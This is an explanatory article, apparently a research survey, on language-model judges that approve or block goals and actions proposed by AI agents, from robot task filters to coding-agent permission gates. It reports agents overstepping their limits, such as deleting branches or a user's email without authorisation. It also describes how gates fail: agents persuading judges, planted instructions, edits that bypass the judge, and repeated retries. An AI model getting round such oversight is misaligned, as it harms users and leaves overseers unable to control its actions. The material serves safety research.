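# Language-model judges as approval gates for goals that AI agents set themselves

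## Agents that propose their own goals, and why people cannot review them all

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that takes a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or moving a simulated body, and observes the result of each before continuing. Most agents get their goals from a person, but some write goals for themselves or for other agents, and they can write them much faster than people can read them. One response is an approval gate, where a second language model must approve each proposed goal before an agent may act on it. How much people can rely on the gate depends on how often the second model errs, and on what happens to those errors once the first model starts proposing whatever gets approved.

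### Agents without an assigned task

Researchers call an agent that sets its own goals *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, LMA3, which acted in a text-only simulated kitchen. The kitchen came with no list of goals and no score, so ChatGPT supplied both. After each episode, ChatGPT read the record and described up to ten things the agent had achieved, and these descriptions became goals to practise. After 4,000 episodes, it also suggested a larger goal before each new episode and split it into two to four subgoals that the agent had already mastered. It then judged whether the attempt had succeeded. Over 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected around 9,000 distinct goal descriptions. Many were small, like slicing a yellow potato. Some were looser, like tidying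 up by putting the knife in its drawer, and one was to waste food. Nobody approved the goals beforehand, which was unnecessary because the kitchen was simulated.

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B, tools for reading and writing files, and added a step to its working loop that required it to write down a task before starting. If a user supplied a task, the agent could refine or replace it. Without a user's task, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for finding perfect squares, all common exercises in the text that such models are trained on. Although the agent solved its tasks well, it was bad at choosing them. When it failed to record a finished task in its memory file, it proposed the same task again on the next run. User feedback changed what it proposed next, but only briefly,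 because the agent never saved the feedback.

A year later, larger models were far less repetitive. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, left thirteen agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, each alone on a simulated island for thirty hours. The starting files described the agent as curious and easily bored but set no task. The agents built towers, laid out pictures in blocks, set up bowling and ran experiments on the island's physics, and their thirteen histories differed considerably. Six agents found a way to throw a block in mid-jump that the simulator's designers had not known was possible. The set-up did not require a goal, and the agents' goals appeared in their running commentary, often just before the action. This complicates installing an approval gate, because a gate can only review a goal that the agent has first written out as a separate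 proposal. Cloos and colleagues call for extra monitoring and containment while agents have this much freedom.

Some of these agents act outside simulations. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks with access to the internet and payment systems, and gave them no task beyond keeping themselves going on a fixed monthly budget. People created accounts, repaired failures and made changes the agents asked for, but did not direct the agents' daily activity. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) points out that systems for scientific discovery, by contrast, generate subgoals, such as which candidate to inspect next, within a problem that a person has chosen, and do not yet formulate the problems themselves.

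Agents that can choose their own goals often do so by criteria that have little to do with safety. For example, *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent to practise the goals on which its ability was changing fastest. The agent estimates its present and past chances of success at each goal $g$, and practises $g$ more often when the gap $|C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{past}}(g)|$ is larger. A harmful goal can score as high on this measure as a harmless one.

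There is some evidence that language models, despite having learned from human writing, choose goals differently from people. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game where players choose which of six potions to try to brew. People gradually explored the potions and learned to make them, each in their own way. Most of the models either kept repeating one recipe or did surprisingly poorly, and telling them to reason step by step or to act like the human participants helped only a little. The result counts against treating a model's choice of goal as a substitute for a person's, although choosing among six harmless, imaginary potions is very different from setting open-ended goals.

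### The gate and its two errors

The *goal generator* is the model or agent that proposes goals, and a *proposal* is one candidate goal, written in language, before anyone acts on it. The *judge* is the language model that approves or rejects proposals at the gate, though the word also means a language model that scores an agent's work as a training reward. A judge makes a *false approval* when it lets a bad proposal through, and a *false rejection* when it blocks a harmless one. The *base rate* is the share of proposals that are bad before any gate screens them.

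The base rate of bad proposals matters as much as the quality of the judge. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge reviews 10,000 proposals, approving 10% of the bad ones and blocking 5% of the harmless ones. If 1% of the proposals are bad, 10 bad ones get through, and about one approved proposal in 940 is bad. The judge also blocks 495 harmless proposals to stop 90 bad ones. If 20% are bad, the same judge lets 200 bad ones through, and about one approved proposal in 39 is bad.

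Most published error rates come from two research literatures that use "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite senses. A gate on an agent's actions detects danger, so a positive is an alarm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the gate on commands in the company's coding agent, defines the false-negative rate as the share of dangerous actions that get through. In research on reward judges, which detect correct answers, a positive is an acceptance. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) defines the false-positive rate as the share of maths problems on which a judge accepts a worthless answer as correct, and *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses the term in the same way.

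| What the judge does | In work on action gates | In work on reward judges |
|---|---|---|
| Lets a bad item through (false approval) | false negative | false positive |
| Blocks a good item (false rejection) | false positive | false negative |

Anyone who carries "false positive" across from the first literature to the second will take a dangerous judge for a merely fussy one.

### The hours it would take to read everything

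If a group of agents produces 10,000 proposals a week and a person needs two minutes to review each one, reviewing them all takes about 333 hours. That is almost twice the number of hours in a week, so the work would require more than eight people, each reviewing proposals for 40 hours a week.

Both numbers are assumptions, and the reviewing load is proportional to each. Two minutes is more than enough to review a goal like slicing a potato, but probably far too short for one like reorganising a company's customer records. The volume is plausible, since a single run of LMA3, with one agent in one kitchen, produced about 6,000 proposals by suggesting one goal per episode after the first 4,000 episodes. At two minutes each, those would take 200 hours to read. More agents can be added with more computing time, but more reviewers have to be hired and trained. Each proposal is also likely to take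 longer to understand as agents become more capable.

Coding agents already put a similar load on their users, who review actions rather than goals. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to permission prompts, and users approve 97% of the prompts. Anthropic takes this rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex. The rate alone doesn't show that, since most of the commands are probably safe, but tests of how well people catch bad commands support Anthropic's interpretation.

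Users treat plans differently from single commands, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A plan is closer to a goal than a single command is, so this is some reason to think that people review proposals more carefully than individual actions. The rejection rate is weak evidence about safety, since a developer may reject a plan for being clumsy as readily as for being dangerous. These users had also asked for the work and knew what they wanted, unlike someone reviewing goals that an agent set itself.

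### Judging a goal, an action or a finished output

One of the incidents behind Anthropic's gate began when a user asked the coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel lines of work in a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The deletion is explicit in the command, but a judge that sees only the goal, which sounds like housekeeping, has to predict it.

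The difficulty is easy to state formally. To judge a goal $g$ by its consequences, a judge has to estimate something like

$$\sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid g)\, h(\tau),$$

where $\tau$ runs over the courses of action that the agent might take and $h(\tau)$ is the harm that each would do. The probabilities depend on the agent and its tools as well as on the wording, so the same sentence can be a safe goal for one agent and a reckless one for another. With a concrete command, the judge knows the next step and usually the situation in which the agent will take it, and has only the effects left to predict. With a finished output, the work is already there to inspect, often beside a correct answer.

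A large advantage of judging goals is that one decision can prevent hundreds of actions before any harm occurs. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers safety checks for robots and similar agents, compares checks at three stages. A check on the instruction can stop an unsafe request before planning begins. A check on the plan can assess the consequences of the whole course of action. A check on each low-level action has the most context but has to keep up with the agent as it acts. The paper also warns that a check that reads only text may miss risks that are obvious from the scene, and a gate on written goals normally reads only text.

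Nearly all the measurements concern actions and outputs rather than goals. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the judge is given the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and one candidate action, and either allows the action or blocks it as unrelated or unsafe. *StepGuard* (2026) trains a judge to do the same task with the history of earlier steps as context, and also to diagnose completed runs. The reward judges that Lyu and colleagues study grade finished answers to maths problems. Even when an agent invents its own tasks, the judge tends to be used only after the attempt. In *AgentEvolver* (2025), a system that trains an agent on tasks it has generated, the language-model judge scores the attempt against a reference solution and does not assess whether the task was a good idea. The judge in LMA3 likewise assessed whether the agent had achieved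 its goal, and Colas and colleagues put its error rate at 9% in each direction after checking it against human labels on 100 attempts.

There is little direct evidence on approval gates for goals. In Google DeepMind's AutoRT, one of the few systems with such a gate, a language model screens tasks that another model has proposed for robots. A similar check is in everyday use in Anthropic's coding agent, where it judges goals that one agent sets for another. When the coding agent delegates part of its work to a second agent, Anthropic checks the task before the handover, because the second agent receives it as though a user had written it, and everything done to carry it out then looks authorised. Anthropic has published error rates for its gate on tool calls, but no separate figure for delegated tasks.

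Error rates from action gates are therefore only a rough guide to those of goal gates. They probably understate a goal gate's errors, since the judge of an action has more information. A goal gate could recover some of that information by requiring a fuller proposal that lists the intended steps and tools, though a longer text also gives the generator more room to persuade the judge. Results on reward judges are a weaker guide to a goal gate's accuracy, but they are more useful as evidence of what a generator learns when it is rewarded for approval.

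### Open-ended agents, and oversight that has to keep up

The most extreme form of self-directed agent is an open-ended system, which keeps producing new things without a fixed end. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines this precisely. An observer watches a sequence of artifacts, which may be designs, strategies or goals, and tries to predict the later ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the error in predicting the artifact at time $T$ from everything up to time $t$. The system is *novel* if, for any fixed $t$, there is always a later artifact with a higher expected error, and *learnable* if a longer history always lowers the expected error. It is open-ended for that observer if it is both novel and learnable. A television showing random noise is not open-ended, because nothing new appears once the observer has learned the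 pattern of the noise.

Hughes and colleagues want such systems built. They argue that a superhuman intelligence would have to make discoveries that no person has made, and that a model trained on a fixed collection of human text is unlikely to acquire that ability, because discovery depends on trying things and adjusting to the results. Their model is the scientific method, with its repeated cycle of proposing, testing and recording. Agents that set their own goals are one of the routes they describe, with language models steering the search towards what people find interesting. For safety, they say, people must understand at least part of what the system makes, or they cannot guide it. They add that a system people can no longer understand is no longer learnable, and so is no longer open-ended for human observers. This is a good reason to make understanding part of the specification, but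 it does not provide the 333 hours a week that review would take. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they ask that the system itself bring unexpected and important artifacts to people's attention.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, start from nearly the same definition and conclude that safety work has to come before deployment. If later artifacts are always harder for an observer to predict, a check made today is weak evidence of what the system will produce in a year. One artifact's estimated risk can be below the acceptable limit $\epsilon$ while a later one from the same system exceeds it, so certifying the system once is not enough. The definition guarantees surprising artifacts but not harmful ones, and they acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone do not imply a drift away from human values. For that claim they rely on incidents with present-day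 agents, including one that began deleting a user's email after it lost the instruction to ask first. To the objection that such systems may be impossible to constrain without spoiling them, they reply that they want the risks analysed early and are not asking for broad limits on development. Since people cannot review everything the agents produce, they propose layers of oversight in which cheap monitors screen everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable or more expensive supervisors. They suggest language-model judges as one way to estimate novelty and risk, and they argue that the overseer must keep learning as the agent does. They offer this as a direction for research and report no test of it. Someone would also have to measure the judge's error rates again each time it changed.

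## What the gate does, from proposal to decision

A gate's designer has to decide what the judge reads besides the proposal, which rules it applies, whether it returns a verdict or a score, and what happens to rejected proposals. AutoRT, the Google DeepMind robot system, is the fullest published example of a gate on goals proposed by a model. Its models are long out of date, but later gates follow much the same steps.

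### A gate on robots' own tasks

AutoRT collected training data by sending robots around office buildings to find things to do. A language model wrote more than 6,650 different tasks for them. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system ran for seven months in four buildings and recorded about 77,000 episodes, each one attempt at a task. At the peak, more than 20 robots worked at once, and each supervisor oversaw three to five of them.

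One proposal from the tests was to use the scissors to cut a piece of paper on the table. A model that reads images described the scene from the robot's camera and listed objects in it, and a language model turned the description into a list of tasks. A second prompted model then read the list, along with written rules, a summary of the ways the robot could carry out a task, and some worked examples. It either assigned each task to a scripted picking routine, a learned controller or a person steering the robot remotely, or rejected it and gave a reason. It rejected the scissors task because the rules barred sharp objects, but assigned it to a remote operator when the researchers removed the rules from its prompt. After this filtering, the robot drew one of the accepted tasks at random, and the system dropped the rest.

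Ahn and colleagues called the rules a *robot constitution*. They adapted the first group from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, so that a robot may not injure a human, must protect itself and must obey orders, in that order of priority. Asimov had put obedience above self-protection, but they reversed the two because they worried that people would ask for tasks that endangered the robots. A second group of rules barred tasks involving living things, sharp objects or electrical equipment. A third said that the robot had only one arm and could not lift anything heavier than a book. The filter received these rules and the wording of the tasks, but not the description of the scene. It could reject the scissors task because the wording mentioned scissors, but it could not distinguish an empty cup from one full of hot coffee.

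To measure the filter, Ahn and colleagues labelled all 259 tasks that the system had proposed in 64 scenes. They judged 31 (12%) unsuitable. The filter rejected 17 of these and approved the other 14, a false-approval rate of 45%. It also rejected 28 of the 228 suitable tasks, so most of its rejections were mistakes. Suitable tasks made up 88% of the proposals and 93% of the approvals. "Unsuitable" covered both unsafe tasks and tasks the robot could not do, so the 45% is not a rate for dangerous goals alone.

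All 14 false approvals were tasks for remote operation, and the operators refused every one. Ahn and colleagues attribute the errors to the prompt for that mode, which asked for creative and varied tasks. The operators caught the errors because they were about to do the tasks themselves, but they controlled only 3,060 of the episodes. In nearly all the others, the robot was running the scripted routine, which could only pick things up, so a bad task could do little harm. Staff also removed dangerous objects in advance, and someone had to keep the robots in sight unless barriers surrounded the area.

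A second test used five scenes containing people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals. When the researchers prompted the generator to propose unsafe tasks, the filter caught 34 of 36 bad ones with the constitution in its prompt and 4 of 36 without it. When the generator also had the constitution, only 15 of its 50 tasks were bad, but the filter caught just two thirds of them. The remaining bad tasks are probably the ones that the rules describe least clearly, so a filter using the same rules is likely to miss them too. The samples are small, but a gate's success against blatantly bad proposals is a poor guide to its performance against a generator that has been given the rules to follow.

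AutoRT's filter checked both whether a task was allowed and whether the robot could do it. Some systems filter tasks for interest instead. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) writes tasks and simulated environments as code. A model compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive, and the system discards the task if it is not interestingly new. Its forerunner, *OMNI* (2023), kept boring tasks but multiplied their sampling weight by 0.001. These interest filters work much like approval gates, but passing one is no evidence that a goal is acceptable, because a harmful goal may well be more novel than a harmless one.

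### Where the rules come from

AutoRT had only eight rules and a slot for a human command, and eight rules cannot cover everything that might go wrong in a kitchen. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used models to write longer constitutions in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They started from ordinary photos of homes and offices. A model proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator edited it into the photo. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, and rules to prevent the bad ones. To refine a rule, a model invented a situation in which the rule gave the wrong answer, amended the rule, and looked for another such situation.

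Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions by asking Gemini 1.5 Pro whether an instruction violated the rules and checking its answers against people's. The best constitution averaged 84.3% over two tests. In the ordinary test, the model scored 87.7% with that constitution and 83.6% with none. In the other test, the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still to follow any constitution strictly. The model then scored 80.9% with the constitution and 33.6% without. Part of that gap comes from the set-up, because the model without a constitution had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, and the prompt had reversed that judgement. The results suggest that written rules add little to a judge with sound values and much more to one without them, provided that it still follows the rules.

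Detailed rules also take time to read. The best constitution is about 298,000 characters long, or roughly 50,000 words, while one less than a twentieth as long averaged 82.3%. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit every constitution before use. That is a good use of scarce human attention, because people have to read the rules only once, but it is also a reason to prefer the shorter constitution. More rules also give the judge more chances to misapply one. In a live demonstration, the judge objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items.

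### Scores, thresholds and a view of the scene

Sermanet and colleagues also sketched, but did not build, a separate "safety brain" that would check every instruction before the robot acted on it. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, built something close to it, with checks at three points. The task gate screens the user's instruction before planning starts. The action gate reviews each movement or skill that the planning model proposes. The commit gate checks steps that may be irreversible, currently opening the gripper and pouring. At each gate, a fast model called Jev gives a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1, and the gate approves if

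$$s > \tau,$$

where the threshold $\tau$ is 0.5 for tasks and actions and 0.3 for commitments. Raising $\tau$ reduces false approvals and increases false rejections. The commit gate is the most lenient of the three, although it guards the steps that are hardest to undo.

Unlike AutoRT's filter, Jev receives the current camera images. One test instruction is to put the item on the left into the water on the right, and only the images show that the item is a phone.

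Only the task gate can end a task. When either of the other gates rejects something, the planner looks at the scene again and tries another way, or gives up. Zhu and colleagues let the planner choose whether to retry because it reasons better than Jev. The planner learns the verdict but not the score, and Jev gives no reasons. This makes it harder for a planner to work out what would barely pass, but also harder for it to fix its plan.

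In 92 simulated tasks, LEASH cut the rate of harmful runs, including near misses, from 11.2% to zero with GPT-6 Astra as the planner, and from 61.2% to 12.7% with the weaker GPT-6 Luna. These figures do not isolate the effect of the gates, because LEASH also gives the planner a written safety policy that the planners in the comparison runs lacked. Zhu and colleagues did not test the two separately.

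Their logs of individual decisions are more useful here, because the task gate's job is close to judging a goal. The gate blocked only about half of the unsafe instructions, and another fast model in the same role blocked about a fifth. GPT-6 Astra, as the planner, then refused every remaining instruction in the category of tasks harmful from the outset. That worked because the instructions came from a user and the planner was an independent second check. When an agent sets its own goals, the second check may be the same model that proposed the harmful goal, so the gate has to block a much larger share of harmful goals itself.

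A goal gate can use a more accurate judge even if it is slower. GPT-6 Luna was the most accurate task gate that Zhu and colleagues tried, but it took about 12 seconds per review, compared with 2 seconds or less for Jev, and a robot may need ten or more reviews in a single task. That delay would hardly matter for a goal that is checked once, before hours of work.

### Asking a person

A gate can also escalate to a person. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which screens commands that people give to robots. A language model first lists the hazards and any missing facts, and a fixed procedure then makes the decision. SafeGate rejects a command if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent. It asks the user if an important fact is missing, such as what is in the bottle that the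 robot should take to someone. If a hazard matches none of its templates, it asks the user to write a new template. It authorises all other commands.

Escalation is useful only if it is selective. On a benchmark of 230 commands, SafeGate authorised 92.8% of the safe commands and none of the unsafe ones, and it referred 4.8% of the safe ones to a person. GPT-4o, making the same three-way choice from a single prompt, also authorised no unsafe commands, but it referred 48.2% of the safe ones. With 10,000 harmless proposals a week and two minutes to review each referral, people would spend about 160 hours a week on GPT-4o's referrals and 16 on SafeGate's. However, SafeGate referred only 28.3% of the ambiguous commands, while GPT-4o referred 91.3%. Obi and colleagues created both SafeGate and the benchmark, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the exact rates matter less than the trade-off between avoiding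 needless referrals and catching ambiguous commands.

### Two gates in everyday use

The most widely used gates check the actions of coding agents. Anthropic made one of them, auto mode, the default on most Claude Code plans in August 2026. The agent can normally read files and edit those in the user's project without a check, since the user can review and reverse the edits later. Most other actions go first to a fast filter, which approves or blocks them and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the judge looks at the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and the second answer is final.

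The purpose of the two stages is to save time and money by reasoning only about doubtful cases. But the second stage sees only what the first has blocked, and this fixes the direction in which it can change the error rates. Let $r_1$ be the chance that the filter blocks a harmless action and $r_2$ the chance that the second stage upholds that block. Let $m_1$ be the chance that the filter approves a dangerous action and $m_2$ the chance that the second stage releases a dangerous action that the filter had caught. For the whole gate,

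$$\text{false rejections} = r_1 r_2, \qquad \text{false approvals} = m_1 + (1-m_1)\,m_2.$$

The second stage can therefore only turn rejections into approvals, which can correct false rejections but also add false approvals. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and the full gate blocked 0.4%, so the second stage corrected about 95% of the false rejections. It also approved some dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

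The judge applies written rules in order of rank. Hard blocks have no exceptions, while an exception on the user's list or an explicit request from the user can lift a soft block. The request must be specific. In Anthropic's example, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise it to force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but asking it to force-push a particular branch does. The judge treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

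The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own prose, because an agent can argue for a bad action by claiming, for instance, that the user has already approved it. The gate also withholds the results of commands, because they might include hostile instructions from a web page or file. This means the judge sometimes cannot tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the judge cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. When Anthropic added the agent's prose and the command results, the judge became worse at catching overeager actions. When the judge saw only the commands, it caught the most overeager actions but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

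OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can work freely inside a restricted area called a *sandbox*. When it wants to do something outside, such as use the network, a gate called Auto-review has a separate agent decide whether to allow it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat an approval as one more obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to decide whether to approve the action, and developers can test and improve it independently. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected 7. After those rejections, the agent found a safer way in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. Reviewing only the actions that leave the sandbox saves a lot of work, but the reviewer never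 sees what the agent does inside it.

OpenAI also shows its judge more than Anthropic does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the judge reads the agent's visible updates and the relevant command results, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look up missing facts without changing anything. This extra information helps with the problem of the unknown job, but it exposes the judge to the persuasive text that Anthropic removes. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the judge into approving commands, though they do not attribute this to what the judge reads.

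Both companies return rejections to the agent and tell it to find a safer approach instead of a way round the block. A false rejection then usually leads to one retry without an interruption. But every retry also gives the judge another chance to approve a bad proposal. If a judge approves 10% of bad proposals and its errors are independent, at least one of three bad proposals will pass 27% of the time, and at least one of twenty will pass 88% of the time. Real errors are not independent. A judge may reject the same idea consistently, and an agent that knows why it was rejected may be more likely to get its next attempt approved.

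For this reason, both gates limit the number of rejections. Auto mode pauses after 3 in a row or 20 in a session and goes back to asking the user. Auto-review interrupts the agent after 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, within one turn. These limits are less useful when no one is there to respond. Anthropic's original design ended an unattended run that reached the limit. According to its current documentation, *Permission modes*, the action stays blocked but the agent keeps working. Agents that set their own goals will often run unattended, so the designers of a goal gate have to decide in advance who receives an escalation and what stops until that person answers.

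### Which choices carry over to goals

Keeping the judge separate from the agent makes as much sense for goals as for actions. But when an agent sets its own goal, the judge has no user request to check it against. Under auto mode's rule on unrequested actions, the judge would have to reject every such goal. A written constitution can replace the request, as it did in AutoRT, but it is a weaker standard, because a judge can't tell from a list of prohibitions whether anybody wants a goal, only whether it is forbidden.

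Sandboxing applies only partly to goals. A gate could let through goals that need nothing outside a restricted area, but the agent may not know what it will need until it is well into the work. In Zhu and colleagues' LEASH, each approval is a temporary "lease" that covers only the current task, action or operation, and the planner has no standing permission to act. Approval of a goal could likewise come with a fixed set of tools and files, and an action gate could stop the agent if it tried to use anything else.

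Hiding the generator's reasoning from the judge is much harder. Anthropic can delete an agent's explanation of a command because the command does the same thing without it. A goal is written in prose, and its wording may include the argument for approving it. Suppose an agent proposes to free up space on a shared drive by removing files that nobody needs. The phrase "that nobody needs" limits what the agent will delete, but it is also an unsupported claim that makes the deletion sound harmless. The gate can't remove the phrase without changing the goal, but the judge may believe the claim if the phrase stays in.

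A fixed form with no field for reasons might help. The generator would still choose the words, so the judge also needs evidence from another source. LEASH gets this from its cameras. Claude Code similarly checks the state of the project before a command that would discard unsaved work, and shows the judge whether there is any to lose. A gate on the shared-drive proposal could look up who owns the files and when someone last opened them. Those records could also contain hostile text, which is Anthropic's reason for hiding command results, so passing the judge only dates and owners' names would be safer than passing it the contents of the files.

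Rejecting a goal can be simpler than rejecting an action. A coding agent needs an explanation when the gate blocks a step, because it still has a job to finish. A goal generator can usually propose something else, so the gate can drop a rejected goal without explanation, as AutoRT did, which gives the generator less to learn from.

The limits on rejections would need to change, because a goal generator may produce thousands of proposals. A judge that wrongly rejects 5% of harmless proposals would reach Anthropic's limit of 20 total rejections after about 400 of them, or in less than seven hours at 10,000 proposals a week. A limit on the share of proposals rejected, like OpenAI's 10 in 50, is better suited to this volume. But it would never stop a generator whose bad proposals were a small, steady fraction of its output, however many of them the judge approved.

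## How often judges approve what they should not, and how people compare

Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for the gates on their coding agents. The rates are for actions rather than goals. They come from tests in which nobody trained the agent against the judge, so they measure how well a judge performs before any optimisation pressure.

Auto mode's second stage keeps false rejections down to 0.4%, measured on 10,000 real commands, but it also approves more dangerous actions. Anthropic collected 52 dangerous actions that its coding agent had attempted in employees' sessions. The fast filter alone approved 6.6% of them and the full gate approved 17%, so the second stage must have released about 11% of the dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

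Seventeen per cent of 52 is nine actions, which is very few to base a rate on. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval,

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ the number of cases, and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. With $\hat p = 9/52$, it runs from about 9% to 30%. Even that range assumes that the 52 actions are typical of dangerous actions in general. They came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out whatever nobody noticed. A judge would probably find those actions harder too, and the true rate may be higher. Anthropic also used the same 52 actions to tune the fast filter, which tends to flatter the result.

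OpenAI's figures look better. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions, in which an agent goes further than its user wanted, and rejected 0.9% of a sample of requests that users had approved. But synthetic cases may be easier to judge than real ones. Anthropic's gate missed only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. 0.9% is also the false-rejection rate only if the users were right to approve those requests, and people are poor at judging what to approve.

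How often a judge misses dangerous actions depends a lot on what counts as dangerous. When OpenAI tested Auto-review on hostile instructions planted in material the agent reads, it denied 99.3% of cases in three categories of attack. Across all categories, including deleting or tampering with data, it denied 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that the judge considered most of the additional misses too minor to block, and that researchers often agreed.

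### Recognising the danger and misreading the consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion or overwritten history, but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, the user might have asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) or approved something similar earlier in the session. Anthropic tried rewriting the judge's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

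Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested this skill separately. They kept an operation, such as a refund, identical and changed the evidence about who had authorised it. The permission was valid in two versions and invalid in the other two, for example because someone had withdrawn it, so a judge that always approves or always blocks gets half of the cases wrong. Two of the eight judges, one of them the mid-sized open model Qwen3.5-27B, got all 160 cases right. A third approved 58 of the 80 forbidden operations. A fourth, built to detect harmful content, approved 72, presumably because a forbidden refund contains nothing offensive.

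Of 1,215 harder requests drawn from formal access rules, 448 were forbidden. Qwen3.5-27B approved one of these, while the smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261. A capable judge can therefore apply written permissions very accurately, but Anthropic's judge had the much harder task of inferring consent from casual remarks. This is a reason to give a judge of goals an explicit grant that states what the agent may pursue, on which systems and until when. A loose mission such as "keep the shared drive tidy" can lead the judge to make the same error as "clean up the PR".

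Jing and colleagues also found that a bad judge can look safe. When they asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured report, it returned no usable decision in about three quarters of the cases, and the gate blocked those by default. Almost no forbidden operations got through, but only 10 to 13 of the 80 permitted ones were completed.

### Why another test found that 81% got through

Ji, Li and colleagues ran the first independent test of auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026). They wrote 128 requests about maintaining software systems in which the user's aim was clear, but the exact target, the reach of the effects or the level of risk was not. The agent responded with 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe actions (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

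Part of the gap between 17% and 81% comes from actions that the judge never saw. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits to files inside the user's project, which auto mode does not check. Among the 160 that reached the judge, it approved 70.3% of the unsafe ones. If $u$ is the share of unsafe actions that bypass the judge and $m$ is the judge's own false-approval rate, the whole gate lets through

$$u + (1-u)\,m.$$

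Setting this to 0.81 with $m = 0.703$ gives $u \approx 0.36$, so more than a third of the unsafe actions bypassed the judge. The bypass was worst in clean-up tasks, where agents tended to edit the underlying files when the usual command was unavailable. In those tasks, 92.9% of the unsafe actions got through.

The rest of the gap comes mainly from the choice of cases. Suppose a judge misses 5% of clear-cut dangers and 70% of ambiguous ones. If 18% of the dangers in a test are ambiguous, the judge will miss about 17% overall, and if all of them are, it will miss 70%. A false-approval rate therefore depends on both the judge and the mix of cases, and it can't be applied to a different mix without adjustment.

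In Ji and colleagues' test, the judge blocked 31.9% of the safe actions it saw and only 29.7% of the unsafe ones, so its verdicts on these tasks were about as useful as blocking three actions in ten at random. Goal gates may have the same problem, because a short goal usually resembles the requests in that test, with a clear aim and the details left open. Anthropic has changed its judge since then, so the exact figures may be out of date, but 17% is probably optimistic for a gate that reads one-sentence goals.

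Some dangers are not visible in the text a judge reads. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 102 tasks in which an ordinary command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote protected files. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. Without a gate, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Auto mode, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge instead of Anthropic's own, reduced this to 62.7%. A more cautious judge that read the whole dialogue reduced it to 17.6%, but blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions.

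Wu and colleagues then ran each command in a sandbox, gave the judge a report of what it had done, and undid the changes if the judge objected. Harm fell to 7.8% and false rejections to 1.0%. They also tried having the model predict the effects from the command and the files it used. That lowered harm to 3.9%, but the judge still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Prediction made the judge cautious without helping it distinguish harmful commands from harmless ones. A goal gate nearly always has to rely on prediction, since nobody can run hours of open-ended work in advance to see where a goal leads. If its designers make it strict enough to stop most hidden harm, it may well reject a large share of harmless proposals.

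High accuracy on individual decisions may also do little to improve the final outcome. In *OSGuard*, the best judge classified 79.9% of 324 computer actions correctly. That judge then guarded an agent through 45 ordinary tasks, each with a hazard added to the computer's files or settings. Without the judge, 17 tasks ended with the work done but something damaged or exposed, compared with 15 when the judge was used.

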